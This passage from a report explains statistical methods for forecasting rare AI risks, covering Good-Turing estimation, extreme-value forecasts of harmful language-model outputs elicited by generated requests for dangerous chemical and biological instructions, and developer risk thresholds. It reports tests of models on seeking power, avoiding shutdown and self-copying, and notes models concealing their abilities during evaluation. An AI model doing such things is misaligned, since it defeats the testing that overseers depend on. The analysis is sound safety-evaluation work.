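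Repetition can also make the evidence look stronger than it is. Zhang and colleagues noted in their work on OMNI that a program can satisfy a novelty measure with trivial variations. If the 3,000 checked items were 300 designs in ten nearly identical versions each, the reviewers would have only about 300 independent checks, and the upper limit on the share of hazardous designs would be about 1 in 100. If the next 20,000 items were all distinct designs, up to 200 of them could be hazardous.

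### The chance that the next item is new

The observer can at least estimate how often items of a new kind will appear. The method is called Good-Turing estimation. Alan Turing developed it while breaking Enigma codes during the Second World War, according to his colleague I. J. Good, whom *STADS* (2018) cites. The estimate is

$$\widehat{U}=\frac{s}{n},$$

where $n$ is the number of observations and $s$ is the number of kinds seen exactly once. If 400 kinds have appeared once each in 10,000 observations, the chance that the next observation will be of a new kind is about 4 per cent.

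This is because 400 of the 10,000 observations are the only ones of their kind, so an observation picked at random would have had a $400/10{,}000=0.04$ chance of being new if it had come last. The observer can therefore expect to wait about $1/0.04=25$ observations for the next new kind. Heaps' law would give the same answer for a sequence with 800 kinds and an exponent of 0.5, since new kinds are appearing at a rate of $0.5\times800/10{,}000=0.04$ per observation.

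*STADS* applies the estimate to fuzzing, in which a program tests software on huge numbers of generated inputs. *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas, 2026) applies it to reports from people testing software before its release. The formula is the same, but what it estimates depends on where the observations come from. A fault that a fuzzer rarely triggers may affect thousands of users, so only observations of real use can show how many people will meet an undiscovered fault. Tests of an AI system on artificial tasks have the same limitation.

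Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas call the estimate a conservative upper bound, which is true on average. After $n$ observations, a kind with probability $p$ contributes $p(1-p)^{n-1}$ to the expected estimate and a slightly smaller amount, $p(1-p)^n$, to the true chance of something unseen. But a single estimate can easily be too low. In their simulation with 20 equally common faults, the estimate after 25 observations was at least as high as the true value in only 53 per cent of samples. A developer who wants to be confident that the estimate is not too low needs to add a margin.

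The method also assumes independent observations from a population that doesn't change. Software violates this assumption because one fault can prevent users from reaching others. Suppose a fault at the sign-in screen stops one user in ten. Hundreds of people have reported it, so it isn't counted among the faults seen only once. After the developers repair it, those users reach untested code, and up to 10 per cent of all users could meet a new fault there. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas limit their claim to the software in its current state and recalculate when new reports arrive.

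Like that repair, a stepping stone in an open-ended system makes new kinds of items reachable, and the earlier observations contain no sign of them. Good-Turing estimation therefore works best for the near future, before the system has changed much.

With that limitation, an aggregate forecast can improve a risk estimate. At a rate of 4 per cent, 20,000 items will include at most about 800 new kinds. If none of the 800 kinds seen so far was hazardous when it appeared, the upper limit on the hazardous share of new kinds is about 3 in 800, so the observer should expect up to three hazardous new kinds. This assumes that new kinds will be no more dangerous than past ones, which is a weaker assumption than that no new kinds will appear.

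### Forecasting a rare behaviour before anyone sees it

Good-Turing estimation does not require the observer to name what might appear. If the observer can name a harmful behaviour, near misses may indicate how close it is to occurring. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) used near misses to forecast behaviours that had never occurred in testing.

A developer may test a language model on a thousand requests before releasing it to users who will send billions. The model's answers vary, so even a request it nearly always refuses has a small chance of producing a harmful answer. Jones and colleagues call this chance the elicitation probability. They measure it for each test request and study how the highest values grow with the number of requests.

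They use extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. First they convert each probability $p$ into a score,

$$\psi=-\log(-\log p),$$

which rises as $p$ rises. Let $Q(n)$ be the score that only one request in $n$ exceeds. Under fairly general conditions, the highest scores follow a straight line:

$$\log\frac1n=a\,Q(n)+b.$$

Jones and colleagues fit $a$ and $b$ to the ten highest scores in the test and extend the line to larger values of $n$. Suppose the line has a slope at which every tenfold increase in requests halves $-\log p$:

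| Number of requests | Typical elicitation probability of the worst one |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100 million |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10 |

A test of 1,000 requests with one answer each would almost certainly reveal no failures. But from the trend in the first two rows, the developer could predict that 100,000 requests will probably include one that works a tenth of the time.

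The risk can also accumulate when no single request is especially bad. If each of 100,000 requests has a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one is about 63 per cent.

To test the method, Jones and colleagues used Claude models to generate 100,000 requests for instructions on making each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. In most tests, they calculated the probability of one particular harmful answer, which takes much less compute than sampling many answers. They then used 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the worst case among 10,000 to 90,000 others.

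The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability 72 per cent of the time, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28 per cent must have missed by an average of at least 3.5 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 3,000. Most of these probabilities were tiny, so the absolute errors were small, averaging less than 0.02. The method underestimated the risk in 34 per cent of cases, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

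Two other tests were closer to what a developer needs to know. When the researchers sampled real answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, the method correctly predicted in 75 per cent of cases whether the worst request would succeed more than half the time. They also gave a model 100,000 sets of background instructions and asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. On questions where no instructions in the test had made the harmful choice more likely than not, the forecast worst-case probability was off by 0.14 on average. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that a model's choice on such a question may differ from what it does in real work.

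This is the best evidence in the report that an observer can forecast a specific kind of harm. The forecast works because the observer has defined the behaviour and can measure how close the model comes to it. Jones and colleagues did not test what happens when the requests change after release. This omission matters as much here as in the calculation from 3,000 checked items, because attackers adapt and people find new uses for a model. The researchers suggest repeating the forecasts during deployment with fresh requests, which should help if the changes are gradual.

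### Thresholds on a rate and on a named ability

AI developers already use measures of both aggregate progress and specific abilities to decide when to take precautions. One of Anthropic's thresholds is a sustained doubling in the pace of AI research that is attributable to AI. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has levels for named abilities, including "High" and "Critical" levels for cyberattacks.

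Doubled research speed is a reason for general precautions, such as better protection against model theft, more safety staff and more frequent risk assessments. It does not show which dangerous ability will come next. Crossing the threshold does not necessarily stop development. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause whenever its safeguards were inadequate.

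A cyber level leads to more specific measures. Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's framework, a model at the High level needs safeguards before release, and one at the Critical level also needs them during development. OpenAI first treated a model as High in February 2026, as a precaution. In September it placed GPT-6 Astra at the Critical level and limited the model's full cyber abilities to a small group of testers. The interval of about seven months gave OpenAI some time to prepare, but nobody could have known in February how long it would be.

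Each kind of threshold can miss important changes. A rate can stay constant while a dangerous ability arrives, as with the harmful item in an ordinary month of 50. A list of named abilities omits any that its writers did not think of. It may also cover only what a model can do when asked and miss what it does unasked, which was the problem in the attack on Hugging Face.

### False alarms and false reassurance

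In the earlier example, a system produced an average of 50 independent items a month. Suppose the developer sets an alarm at 65. Chance alone will set it off in about 2.4 per cent of months, which gives a roughly one in four chance of a false alarm each year. Requiring two high months in a row reduces that yearly chance to less than 1 per cent. But if the true average does rise to 65, the single-month alarm takes about two months to go off, while the two-month version takes nearly six. A threshold that requires a "sustained" rise likewise produces fewer false alarms but gives less lead time.

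Measurement error can be more serious than chance. If AI caused 80 per cent of the 1.9-fold acceleration that METR researchers estimated at Anthropic, the AI-attributable factor is $1+0.8\times0.9$, or about 1.7. The same calculation for the ends of their interval gives 1.4 and 2.4. If Anthropic's threshold uses a comparable baseline, a company on either side of it could have obtained these results. Including the uncertainty in the 80 per cent would widen the range.

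The choice of baseline can hide an acceleration. If research speeds up by 30 per cent a year and the developer always compares it with the previous year, the ratio will be 1.3 every time and never reach 2. If the developer compares it with a fixed starting year instead, the ratio will reach 2 in about two years and eight months.

Tests of specific abilities have their own sources of error. A model that has seen the answers may pass a test for a dangerous ability it lacks, which causes a false alarm. Testers can also be falsely reassured if they give a model poor tools or too little time, or if the model conceals what it can do. A developer can reduce the danger of false reassurance by acting when it cannot rule an ability out, as OpenAI did with its cyber levels. This leads to more false alarms, each of which delays or restricts a model that may have been safe.

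Incentives can distort both kinds of threshold. Zhang and colleagues cite Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They apply it to programs that optimise a novelty score. A company facing costly restrictions above a threshold also has a reason to choose a favourable index or an easy test. An outside evaluator with access to the underlying data could check for this.

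A rate is most useful for deciding how often to test for named abilities. If a developer tests every three months and research then becomes twice as fast, twice as much progress will happen between tests. To keep that amount the same, the developer has to test every six weeks, which it can do without knowing which ability will appear next.
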